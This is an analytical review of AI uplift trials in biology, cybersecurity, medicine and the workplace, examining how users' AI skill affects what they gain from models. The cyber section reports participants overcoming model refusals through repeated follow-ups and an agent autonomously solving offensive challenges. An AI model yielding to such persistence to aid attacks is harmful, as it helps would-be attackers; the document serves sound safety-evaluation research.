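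Cell culture was unlikely to reveal an effect of AI skill because, according to Hong and colleagues, participants had little trouble getting step-by-step instructions for it. They struggled much more with molecular cloning, where the models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and materials. Someone who was good at checking answers might have gained most on that task, but only 12 people in the treatment arm completed it. Some of the errors may have been too difficult for any novice to correct. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans also report that the models often gave incorrect advice.

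The trial was large enough to detect some differences between participants. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning had 1.91 times the odds of succeeding at cell culture, whichever arm they were in. But differences in uplift are harder to estimate than differences in success. The estimate of how uplift varied with AI experience was about twice as uncertain as the estimate of how success varied with it, so the trial would have needed more than four times as many participants to estimate the first as precisely as it did the second.

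The usage logs are even less informative about skill. Participants in the treatment arm generated between almost no text and 1.4 million tokens. Each additional standard deviation of use was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success at cell culture, but the interval ran from 0.71 to 2.73, which includes both a 29% fall in the odds and a near-tripling. The number of images participants uploaded showed no clear relation to success either. Even a precise estimate would be hard to interpret, because people who are stuck ask more questions. Hong and colleagues suggest that effective use may take more prompting expertise than participants brought or picked up in the course. That may be right, but heavy users would also have done no better than light users if the models had little more to offer them.

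Between weeks 2 and 8 of the trial, belief that the models helped fell in the treatment arm, while participants in the control arm became more convinced that models would have helped them. Participants in both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Disappointment with a model could make people less willing to keep working with it after a poor answer, but the trial did not separately measure persistence.

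### The Los Alamos pilot and the case for description

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports a much smaller trial run by Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a three-day task, five using only the internet and five using both the internet and OpenAI's ChatGPT o1. On the first attempt, three of the five with the model finished, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. Laboratory tests confirmed the intended product for three people with the model and two without it. If the model made no difference, chance alone would produce a first-attempt gap at least this large in its favour about a quarter of the time.

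The paper gives no information about the ten employees' experience with AI, and the procedure would have hidden some of the effect of that experience. When participants said they were stuck, an expert offered help, which could include help writing another prompt. This could offset some of the effect of poor prompting, so the treatment arm's results partly reflect the expert's skill at elicitation.

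Staff watched how volunteers used the models. In an early version of the study, volunteers used a form of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and many found it distracting. Its instructions also repeatedly included pressing a red button on equipment that had none, which confused people who couldn't tell this was wrong. The later model, o1, did not have this problem, but users complained that reading its long answers slowed the work down.

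These observations led the Los Alamos team to argue that uplift studies should give up formal hypothesis tests. The team thinks people vary so much in aptitude, temperament and motivation that it makes little sense to look for statistical significance. It recommends that researchers instead record in detail what participants do at each stage, what mistakes they make and how they interact with the model. Such a record can suggest safeguards. For example, if novices depend on a model to operate equipment, a developer could have it refuse to give specific instructions for common laboratory machines. The team also notes that regulators do not currently use these studies to reach a single yes-or-no decision.

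Variation between people makes effects harder to estimate, which is the reason to randomize participants and recruit more of them. Notes on five people can reveal that long answers slow novices down, but they can't show whether access to the model raises success by 5 percentage points or by 50, because nobody knows how those five would have done without it. Developers who promise to find out whether a model "significantly" helps an attacker need an estimate of how large that effect is.

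As a rule of thumb for sample size, the paper recommends a treatment group about as large as the inverse of the chance that an attacker would give up on the AI system after a failed attempt. If that chance is 1%, the group should number about 100. The aim is to observe kinds of success that occur about 1% of the time, and 100 people would give a 63% chance of seeing at least one. The rule is unusual in accounting for persistence, but it doesn't give the number of people needed to compare the treatment and control arms.

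If observers record the same behaviour for every participant, such as whether they checked the model's figures against another source, researchers can use the records to design a skill test and give it to participants before the next trial.

### RAND's early test of an AI-skilled team

RAND, an American research institute, had already tried varying AI skill with the models of summer 2023. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked teams of three to play attackers and write a plan for one of four scenarios. Teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. Four of the 12 main teams had only the internet. The other eight also had a language model, with four using one model and four using another. Experts then rated how workable the plans were on a scale from 1 to 9. Teams with a model averaged 3.30, compared with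 3.52 for teams without one, a difference that chance could easily produce (P = 0.64). No plan scored high enough to count as satisfactory.

RAND aimed to include one person with relevant language model experience in each main team, and gave every team a two-page introduction to working with an AI assistant. For one scenario, it also added three other teams. Two had little experience with either models or biology. The third was highly experienced with models but lacked a background in biology or operations. RAND added it after the main teams had trouble getting useful help from the models.

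| Team, all in the same scenario | Internet only | With model A | With model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main teams | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| Little experience of models or biology | none | 2.12 | 1.25 |
| Highly experienced with models | none | none | 5.24 |

Among the teams with model B, scores rose by about two points with each step up in AI experience, and the AI-skilled team had the highest score in the study. That score was almost double that of the corresponding main teams (Walsh 2024, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*). At first sight, this looks like strong evidence that AI skill increases uplift.

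From the chat logs and from talking to the team, Mouton and colleagues at RAND concluded that its skill with models had not driven its score. They attributed the biology part of the score mainly to diligent reading of published research. The team also started late, so only four experts rated its plan instead of eight, and the plan did not go through the joint review that had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. Subtracting half a point would leave the team's score at 4.74, still the highest in its scenario but no longer the highest in the study.

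The study also had no team of experienced AI users with only the internet, so readers can't tell whether these people gained more from the model or would have written a better plan anyway. Mouton and colleagues conclude that the make-up of the teams appears to have mattered more than access to a model. But with one team per cell, the study could not separate the effect of AI skill from the effects of domain skill, diligence or luck.

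### Developers' own biology trials

AI companies run uplift trials as part of their safety testing and usually report results by participants' biological training. In 2024, OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students with some background in biology. On a ten-point scale, the model raised the accuracy of answers by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. It raised completeness by 0.82 points for the biologists and 0.41 for the students. The overall effects were not statistically significant.

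Even if the gap between the groups is real, skill with AI may not be the cause. Hong and colleagues point out that people who know a subject can ask a model more precise questions and spot wrong answers faster. To separate the effect of subject knowledge from that of AI skill, OpenAI would have had to compare more and less practised AI users within each group.

Anthropic's more recent trials have found larger effects among specialists. In a 2025 test of Claude Opus 4.5, biologists with doctorates scored 1.97 times as high with the model as with the internet alone. In a 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview with 33 biologists with doctorates, those who used the model averaged 64% of the available marks and those who did not averaged 37%, a ratio of about 1.7. Even the best plans had flaws that would have kept them from working. We cannot tell from the participants' doctorates whether more practised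 AI users would have gained more.

Meta has disclosed even less. It reported running an uplift trial with novices for Llama 4 Maverick, a model anyone can download, but gave no results. A brief note on participants' AI experience can help readers a great deal. Scale AI, for instance, mentions that some of the novices in its trial of computer-based biology tasks had already worked on prompt engineering and evaluating language models.

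### Cyber trials

Cybersecurity researchers, too, have mostly sorted participants by technical skill. *Hacking with AI* (DFRLab, 2024) describes a June 2023 experiment in which people with different amounts of hacking experience played cyber war games using either ChatGPT or search engines and other online resources. RAND ran a much larger trial for the UK AI Security Institute from September 2025 to January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 157 novices and technical participants, half of them with AI, attempted three multi-stage attacks on practice systems.

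Most of the effects were not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without AI. On the easiest one, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. The speed figures cover only people who finished, and those who finished with AI may be different kinds of people from those who finished without it.

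Technical participants gained less than novices, whereas in OpenAI's biology trial the experts gained more. They had less to learn from the model, which would reduce their uplift, but they may also have been better at using AI, which would increase it. Comparing them with novices mixes these two effects, so AI skill could still matter a great deal despite their smaller gain.

Persistence clearly mattered in this trial. Half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those people, about a fifth of everyone who had AI, needed three or more follow-ups. A participant who gave up at the first refusal would have got less from the same model. This kind of persistence would have mattered less in Active Site's laboratory, where the models ran without safety classifiers. The skills that count as AI proficiency therefore depend partly on which safeguards the researchers leave on.

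Hacking competitions have more participants but offer weaker comparisons. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that in a contest called NeuroGrid, 73% of the 120 teams that used AI agents completed at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the 958 human-only teams. Teams registered as one type or the other rather than being randomly assigned, so the 27-point gap cannot be treated as uplift. The advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams, but rank is a result of the contest, so it is a poor substitute for a measure of skill taken beforehand.

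Competitions can still yield a detailed record of how people work with a model. Researchers gave contestants at a live event their own AI assistant and analysed 2,299 chat messages for *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026). They looked for effective strategies and common failures, and tracked whether the person or the assistant was deciding the next step. This analysis comes much closer to measuring AI proficiency than a question about years of use, but it describes behaviour during the task, so it cannot serve as a baseline measure.

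Newer tools also increasingly decide the next step for the user. After its trial, RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program in which Anthropic's models carry out commands themselves, using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, report that it solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had had up to eight hours and the chatbots available in August 2025. The result shows how little skill the same challenges required by April 2026. The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and a person had to step in only when a process hung. Because RAND changed both the models and how they were used, the result does not show how much the earlier participants' lack of AI skill had held them back.

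## Comparing the model alone, the model with a user, and the same prompts on another model

RAND's test of Claude Code removed the human participants but also changed the models. A cleaner comparison keeps the same models and removes only the people. This gives a model-alone score, the model's result on a task when no participant steers it. If a model does better alone than people do with its help, those people got less out of it than they could have, and limited skill with AI is one possible reason.

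### Novices who scored below the models they used

Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests to AI developers, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, made this comparison in the trial behind *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Participants did all the work on computers and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written biology questions over two months, alternating between access to several leading models and access to only the internet. Another 47 people, with technical backgrounds and programming experience, did longer coding tasks. Each stayed in one condition and typically did one task.

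Because the ten non-technical participants worked in both conditions, differences in AI skill between people could not distort the comparison on the written questions. The result still depends heavily on how well those ten used the models.

Access to models multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The paper describes this as being 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly 3.4 times. Novices with models outscored biology experts without them on three of the four tests that both groups took.

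The models often did even better on their own. On a molecular biology test they scored 49% alone, while novices with access to them scored 25%. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biology research, the figures were 61% and 42%. On tests like these, a novice who pasted in each question and copied the answer would probably have beaten the average participant.

About 83% of the participants with models tried to verify the answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Checking helps only if the person can tell a right answer from a wrong one, and without a model these novices got about 5% of the questions right. The link between deference and scores is weaker evidence than the comparison between conditions, because deference is a post-treatment variable and people may defer more on questions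 that the models handle well.

People using a model can score higher than the model does alone. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, novices with models scored 28%, while the average model alone scored 11% and the best scored 21%. On a test of knowledge about human pathogens, novices with models scored 41.3% and the average model alone scored 41.1%. The researchers think that working back and forth with a model is especially useful on open-ended questions. However, a few participants had found questions from Humanity's Last Exam and LAB-Bench posted in full online, which led the team to stop collecting data on Humanity's Last Exam early. Some of the novices' advantage may have come from the web.

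### Where correct answers went missing in a medical trial

A University of Oxford trial shows more precisely where people miss information that a model could have given them. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of everyday medical problems. Participants had to name conditions that might be the cause and choose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was usually a search engine or a trusted health website. The trial ran from August to October 2024, so all three models are now old.

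When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time. They were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care and worse at naming conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs.

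Bean and colleagues then searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which divides the loss into two stages.

| Where a relevant condition appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Model's answer when researchers supplied the full description | 94.9% |
| Model's side of the conversation with a participant | about 69% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% |

The first drop occurred partly because participants left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 opened with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later.

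The second, larger drop came when participants chose among the suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were relevant, so participants chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

The models also made errors. Two participants sent very similar descriptions of a brain haemorrhage. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In two of the 30 conversations, the model first gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones after the participant supplied more detail. A skilled user might have caught some of these errors by rephrasing the question, but giving a model more detail is usually good practice.

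### Why the gap is not a measure of user skill

The difference between the model-alone score and the assisted score does not measure how much poor AI skill lowered the assisted score, because removing the participant usually changes the task as well. In the PCR exercise, for example, a tester's question might already mention the visible reference bands, which a beginner would have to notice and recognize as important.

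The medical participants, too, had to decide which details to pass on. Doing this well takes domain skill as well as prompting skill. Bean and colleagues point out that doctors interview patients because patients may not know which symptoms matter.

To get a rough idea of how much accuracy is lost in conversation, the researchers also had GPT-4o play a patient with no medical knowledge, who read the description and consulted one of the three models. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. More than half of the drop from 94.9% for the models alone to under 34.5% with real users therefore also occurred with simulated users. The remainder is an imperfect estimate of human error, because the researchers had told the simulated patient to use lay language and keep its messages short. The simulation's results also did not predict which scenarios real people would find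 hard.

Scoring rules can widen the gap further. In the medical trial, an answer counted as correct if it included any relevant condition. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that listed several had more chances to be right.

Researchers also decide how to prompt the model. Bean and colleagues asked about conditions and level of care in separate prompts, because the models followed the required format less often when asked about both at once. Participants had to work out for themselves how to divide up the problem. In the Scale AI and SecureBio trial, researchers gave the models the written questions without worked examples. More careful elicitation might have raised the models' scores, in which case the measured gap is too small.

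The choice of model also affects the comparison, because researchers can identify the best model after marking the answers, whereas participants had to choose before they knew which was best. For a long virology task in the same trial, participants received a key scientific paper that the models did not. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions, and they scored the models' refusals as zero. Some of these differences favour the participants and others favour the models, so it is unclear how the scores would compare on equal terms.

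Participants may also have put in less effort than people with more at stake. The medical trial paid a flat £2.25, and most people doing the written biology tasks earned an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers. Someone who is actually ill, or an attacker with a plan, might work much harder to get a good answer from the same model.

Knowing the subject does not reliably enable people using a model to perform as well as the model alone. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which doctors with a language model diagnosed cases only marginally better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

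For hands-on work, testers often cannot compare the model alone with the model and a user. In a PCR exercise, for example, a chatbot cannot load a gel, so testers can score its advice but not its performance on the whole exercise.

### Replaying prompts on another model

Another method is to run the same users' prompts on a different model. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, used it to study why people get better results with a better model. Their December 2023 experiment used two of OpenAI's image generators, DALL-E 2 and the more capable DALL-E 3. The method still applies, although both models are long out of date.

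The analysis covered 1,893 people, each of whom tried to reproduce a target picture by describing it to a randomly assigned model. They had 25 minutes and had to submit at least ten prompts, with a bonus for the best fifth of participants. The researchers generated ten images from each prompt and measured their average similarity to the target. Write Q(model, prompts) for the average similarity when a particular model runs a particular group's prompts. The total gain from having the better model was:

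Q(DALL-E 3, DALL-E 3 users' prompts) − Q(DALL-E 2, DALL-E 2 users' prompts) = 0.0164

This is about a fifth of a standard deviation. It combines two changes, because DALL-E 3 produced better images from a given description and its users also wrote different descriptions. To separate the two, Jahani and colleagues ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 3. The improvement from changing only the model was:

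Q(DALL-E 3, DALL-E 2 users' prompts) − Q(DALL-E 2, DALL-E 2 users' prompts) = 0.0084

The rest came from the change in prompts:

Q(DALL-E 3, DALL-E 3 users' prompts) − Q(DALL-E 3, DALL-E 2 users' prompts) = 0.0079

The model therefore accounts for about 51% of the gain and the prompts for about 48%, with the remainder due to rounding. The researchers reran all the prompts at the same time, including those that went back through their original model, so that any changes OpenAI had made to the models in the meantime would not affect the comparison.

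This even split depends on changing the model first. Jahani and colleagues also ran the DALL-E 3 users' prompts on DALL-E 2, and the result differed from that of the original DALL-E 2 prompts by only 0.0020, which chance could easily produce (P = 0.56). If that difference is treated as zero, changing the prompts first adds nothing, and the later change of model accounts for the whole gain rather than half of it.

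Either way, the new prompts helped only on a model that could use them. If the experiment's results carried over to its work, a company that upgraded its model while its staff kept using their old prompts would get about half of the available improvement. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers expect the same pattern in writing and coding, though the experiment tested only images.

The prompt part measures how users adapted their prompts to the model, not differences in AI proficiency between people. Random assignment should have made the two groups about equally skilled at the start. The DALL-E 3 users wrote prompts that suited their model better because they could see what it did with their earlier ones. Their prompts were 24% longer, with nearly the same proportion of nouns and adjectives, so the extra words probably added description rather than padding.

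A safety team could update an old uplift trial by replaying the participants' prompts on the latest model. The image experiment suggests that this would understate the new model's effect, because real users would adapt to it. In that experiment, replaying the old prompts on the new model produced only half of the gain that the new model's users achieved.

Conversations are also harder to replay than image prompts. The image generators had no memory, so each prompt could be rerun on its own. In a chat, a participant might write that the suggested fix failed. If a newer model had suggested a different fix, the participant might never have sent that message. Researchers can replay opening questions fairly, but to replay later messages they must either keep the old model's replies or invent what the participant would have said. Even a perfect replay would show only whether the advice improved,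 not whether a novice could carry it out.

### Model errors and user errors in the Active Site transcripts

Reading transcripts can show where a particular attempt went wrong. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND published a new analysis of Active Site's laboratory trial, in which access to models had made no significant difference to whether participants completed the core tasks. They focused on a planning step in the cloning task, in which participants chose materials and a method before starting the physical work. Participants could do this step entirely on a computer, so the models should have been especially helpful.

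In the trial's original records, 60 of the 77 people with models requested materials, and 56 of those requested the correct ones, but only 12 went on to succeed. This suggested that planning was easy and that most people failed because they lacked practical skill.

Many of the 56, however, had requested several options, only some of them correct. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks to see what people had actually used in their last attempt. Twenty-seven had used the wrong materials, and another four had combined the right materials with the wrong method. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked.

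| Participants with access to models | Number |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Requested materials but used an unworkable plan | 31 |
| Used a workable plan but failed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

The success rate in the practical part of the task is 41% among the 29 people with workable plans and 21% among all 56. Rodriguez and colleagues describe 41% as an upper bound, since people with bad plans might have failed at the bench anyway. The 29 may also have been more careful or more capable than the rest, which would have helped them with the practical work.

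A faulty plan alone doesn't show whether the model or the participant made the mistake. Hong and colleagues suggested that participants may not have been skilled at prompting. Rodriguez and colleagues later emphasized the models, which made several serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make.

These explanations are compatible. If a participant left out an important detail and the model guessed instead of asking for it, either a more skilled user or a better model would have prevented the error. When Rodriguez and colleagues compared models, they found that mid-2025 models handled low-quality prompts much worse than 2026 models do, so prompt quality and model quality both affected the advice.

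The risk depends partly on whether poor prompting or the models' own errors limited the trial's novices more. If poor prompting was the main obstacle, a practised attacker could already have got much more from the 2025 models than the novices did. If the models would have given wrong advice however well someone asked, practice would have helped little until better models arrived, and those would have helped even unskilled people. Researchers could test this by asking expert prompters to put the same planning problem to the 2025 models. Correct answers would suggest that the participants' prompts were limiting their results.

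The notebook analysis also covers only the people with models, so it shows why they failed but not how much the models' errors reduced uplift. To measure that, researchers would need to know how often people with only the internet made the same planning mistakes. The two arms had similar success rates on this task, so the models' advice probably left people no worse off, on average, than web searches did.

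### Whether newer models need less skilled users

Weak prompting can matter less with better models, as Rodriguez and colleagues found for the planning step. They expect future trials with more advanced models could find greater uplift. Their finding fits a wider pattern reported by Queen and Zou (2026) in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, which retested 50 widely cited claims about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. It classified 44% of the claims as expired, meaning that a fifth or less of the original effect remained, and another 34% as weakened.

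Some of these changes reduce the value of knowing a model's quirks. Newer models are much less likely to drop a correct answer when a user challenges it, so a novice's mistaken doubts do less damage. They are also better at finding facts in the middle of a long text, so knowing where to put those facts matters less. They still have trouble following instructions spread over several messages, though less than older models did, so a user may still benefit from restating the whole problem in a new conversation. Queen and Zou tested models rather than people, so their results don't show how much uplift has changed.

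Some prompting techniques may never have helped much. Knowledge at Wharton reports an experiment in which researchers told six models to act as experts before asking them graduate-level questions. The instruction did not consistently improve accuracy and sometimes made the answers worse.

Detailed subject knowledge does not always improve a prompt either. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven models as agents, which can operate software themselves. They gave the agents prompts with increasing biological detail to imitate increasingly knowledgeable users. The extra detail helped on some tasks but not reliably, and on one task many models appeared to do worse with it. Lee and colleagues think this was because the added information did not address the errors the agents were making.

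Jahani and colleagues offer a simple mathematical reason why skill might matter less as models improve. In their theory, people put effort into prompting until more effort is no longer worth it, and the quality of the result is then:

quality = 1 − k ÷ (θ × s)

Here θ is the model's capability, s is the user's skill and k is the cost of effort. Quality cannot exceed 1, so skilled users have little room left to improve and less skilled users catch up. The formula applies only when θ × s is greater than k. Otherwise, prompting isn't worth the effort and the user gets nothing. The following figures use k = 0.1.

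| Model capability (θ) | Quality for a less skilled user (s = 0.5) | Quality for a highly skilled user (s = 1) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.125 |

Skill makes no difference when the model cannot help anyone. It matters most when the model is just good enough for a skilled user to benefit, and less as the model improves further. A new model could therefore make skill less important for writing a routine email and more important for a difficult laboratory problem that earlier models could not help with. An average over many tasks might hide both changes.

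In the image experiment, weaker performers gained more from the better model than stronger performers did (P = 0.015), mainly because the same prompts produced better images. The benefit of adapting prompts did not differ clearly between stronger and weaker performers. Jahani and colleagues ranked people by their results in the experiment itself, so the larger gain for weaker performers shows that the better model narrowed the spread of results, but not necessarily that it reduced the effect of AI proficiency measured beforehand.

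Software can also rewrite prompts to make up for a user's lack of skill. In a third arm of the experiment, GPT-4 rewrote participants' prompts before DALL-E 3 received them. This removed 58% of the gain from the better model, because GPT-4 often added unwanted details or changed the meaning. The participants did not know about the rewriting, so they could not correct it. A 2026 model would probably rewrite prompts much better, but it would still have to infer what the user wanted.

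Most of this evidence concerns prompting, whereas the larger loss in the medical trial came when people chose among the models' suggestions. A better model might help there by offering fewer wrong suggestions. Bean and colleagues caution that improvements in models may not reach users and could simply widen the gap between what a model can do alone and what people achieve with it. This could happen if novices keep overruling correct answers, because each rejection is more likely to be a mistake as models improve. A novice who rejects the model's answers to ten questions rejects five correct answers if the model is right half the time, and nine if it is right 90% of the time.

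## Workplace experiments: who gains from AI assistance

People often summarize workplace experiments on AI assistance by saying that AI helps novices most. In these experiments, novices are people new to the job, some of whom may have used chatbots for years. Few of the best-known studies measured participants' AI proficiency, so a study may show that gains depend on domain skill without showing whether they also depend on AI proficiency.

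### Gains by skill at the job

The most cited result comes from technical customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) used data from 5,172 agents who got access to an AI assistant at different times, and compared those who already had it with those who did not yet have it. The order of access was not random, so the comparison assumes that the timing was unrelated to how agents' performance was already changing.

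In *Generative AI at Work*, access to an AI assistant raised the number of issues customer-support agents resolved per hour by 15% on average. Less experienced and lower-skilled agents improved in speed and quality, while the most experienced and skilled agents gained a little speed and lost a little quality. The 2023 working paper version reported a 34% gain for novice and low-skilled agents. It also reported suggestive evidence that the assistant spread the best agents' practices to the rest. If so, the best agents gained little because the assistant's suggestions mostly matched what they already did.

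*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2026) reports a randomized experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. AI improved performance on some consulting tasks and worsened it on others that seemed about equally hard. In the 2023 working paper, consultants who scored below average on a preliminary task improved by 43% with GPT-4, while those who scored above average improved by 17%. On a task the researchers chose because GPT-4 handled it badly, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer.

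Otis and colleagues found the opposite pattern in an experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. For five months, the treatment group could ask a GPT-4 business mentor for advice over WhatsApp, while the control group had a standard business guide. The mentor made no difference on average. Owners whose businesses had been doing well did roughly 15% to 20% better with the mentor, and those whose businesses had been doing badly did roughly 8% to 10% worse, with the estimates varying across versions of the working paper. Both kinds of owners asked for advice, but judging from the logs, the struggling owners asked about much harder problems.

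All three studies used models from 2023 or earlier, so the size of their effects is now mainly of historical interest. Later work confirms that the pattern depends on the task. In *Faster, Higher, Stronger?*, Klier (2026) randomly gave some of 128 employees of a multinational industrial company generative AI for three kinds of office work. AI made people more efficient at all three. It also raised quality and narrowed the spread of results when people packaged existing knowledge or created something new, mainly by helping weaker performers. But it lowered average quality and widened the spread when they had to acquire knowledge.

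Sales work is another exception. *Talent management in the age of generative AI*, from the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, describes an experiment at a telemarketing firm in which mainly the higher-skilled employees benefited. As in the misuse trials, experts need less help, which reduces their gain, but they are better at spotting errors, which increases it. Which effect is larger probably depends on how reliable the model is at the task and how easily a weaker performer can spot a mistake.

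### Why these novices may not be new to chatbots

The customer-support study provides particularly little evidence about AI proficiency because agents needed so little of it to use the tool. NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI* describes an assistant that gave agents suggestions while they were dealing with customers. Agents did not have to write a good prompt or know which feature to use. They mainly had to judge whether a suggestion was good, so they had much less to learn than a first-time user facing an empty chat window.

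Even when people do write their own prompts, a comparison between new and experienced staff can give a misleading impression. Suppose a firm gives its staff a chatbot that raises success by 30 percentage points for practised chatbot users and by 10 points for everyone else, no matter how long they have done the job. If 70% of new hires are practised users, compared with 30% of veterans, the average gains are:

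new hires: (0.7 × 30) + (0.3 × 10) = 24 points

veterans: (0.3 × 30) + (0.7 × 10) = 16 points

Job experience makes no difference to the gain from AI here, but people who are new to chatbots gain only a third as much as practised users. A researcher who recorded only years in the job would still report that job novices gained 50% more than veterans. The finding that "novices gain most" therefore doesn't show that a misuse trial loses nothing by recruiting people who have barely used a language model.

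### German apprentices and AI literacy

In a recent experiment, *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, Brosch, Langer and colleagues did ask about skill with AI. They studied 673 final-year IT apprentices at twelve German vocational schools, and randomly gave some of them individual ChatGPT accounts and the rest computers without internet access. After a common baseline task, each apprentice attempted one task from the apprenticeship curriculum and two designed to go beyond it. The two harder tasks required skills employers would expect of a junior software or network engineer.

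ChatGPT raised the apprentices' scores by 26 to 44 percentage points, roughly doubling performance. On tasks beyond their training, scores rose by 26 to 31 points. Part of this gain came from apprentices submitting substantive answers where they would otherwise have left the work blank, especially on the tasks that the control group found hardest. Among those who submitted an answer, apprentices with ChatGPT also scored higher, but this comparison is less reliable because ChatGPT affected who submitted one.

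The gains were generally larger among apprentices whose self-reported AI literacy was above the median, but did not vary systematically with their prior education. The difference by literacy came mainly from questions about using AI effectively, and less from questions about how the technology works. This fits the idea that practical skill with a model increases uplift, and that a person can have this skill without much technical understanding.

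The size and certainty of the difference are less clear. "Generally larger" suggests that the pattern does not hold equally for every task, and in summarizing their findings Brosch and colleagues give no figure for the gap. A rough calculation shows what a trial of this size could detect. If scores had a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error of the difference in uplift between the two halves of the sample would be:

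30 × √(4 ÷ (673 ÷ 4)) ≈ 4.6 points

The true gap would then have to be about 13 points for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A smaller gap could still matter a great deal in practice. For example, if one half of the apprentices gained 33 points and the other half gained 25, the difference would probably not be statistically significant.

The trial's registration, *New Technologies and Productivity* (2025), lists AI literacy as one of two main subgroup analyses, so the researchers are unlikely to have chosen this comparison because the results looked interesting. However, the registration doesn't specify whether the questionnaire before the tasks or the one after them asked about AI literacy. If it was the later one, the treatment may have shaped the answers, as it may have in Active Site's trial. Apprentices who had just done well with ChatGPT may have rated their own skill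 more highly, which would make the gains look larger for literate users even if literacy had no effect.

Self-ratings are also an imperfect measure of skill, in AI literacy scales as in most questionnaires. The apprentices were all about to qualify as IT specialists, so someone below their median could still be well above the general public's average. The experiment therefore compares good users with somewhat better ones, which may understate how much AI proficiency matters in a wider population.

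### METR's developers and the dispute over practice

A lack of practice has been the most popular explanation for a surprising result from METR. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their own open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real tasks from those projects and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

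Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Each developer did some tasks with AI allowed and some without, so differences in AI skill between developers cannot explain the slowdown. But a group with more practice using AI might have worked faster with it than without it.

The developers' domain skill probably contributed to the slowdown, which appeared greater on tasks they already knew well. The developers reported that the models lacked their unwritten knowledge of the projects. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time working with AI on reviewing and cleaning up its output.

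Critics pointed to the developers' limited experience with Cursor. Nearly all had used chatbots, but only 44% had used Cursor. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogged about the trial, thought it mainly showed how steep the learning curve is. The technology executive Emmett Shear argued that using Cursor is a different skill from chatting with a model, and that only one of the 16 developers had more than about a week's experience with it. David Rein, one of the researchers, replied that seven developers had hundreds of hours of experience with language models and another seven had between 10 and 100. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether skill with a chatbot carries over to a coding tool.

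Becker and colleagues had given the developers basic training in Cursor and looked for signs that practice helped.

| Comparison | Effect of AI on task time |
|---|---|
| Developers with and without earlier Cursor experience | Similar slowdown |
| Leaving out each developer's first tasks with AI, up to eight | Similar slowdown |
| Up to 50 hours of Cursor experience | No clear improvement with practice |
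| Over 50 hours, as first published | About 25% faster |
| Over 50 hours, after a correction | About 0% |

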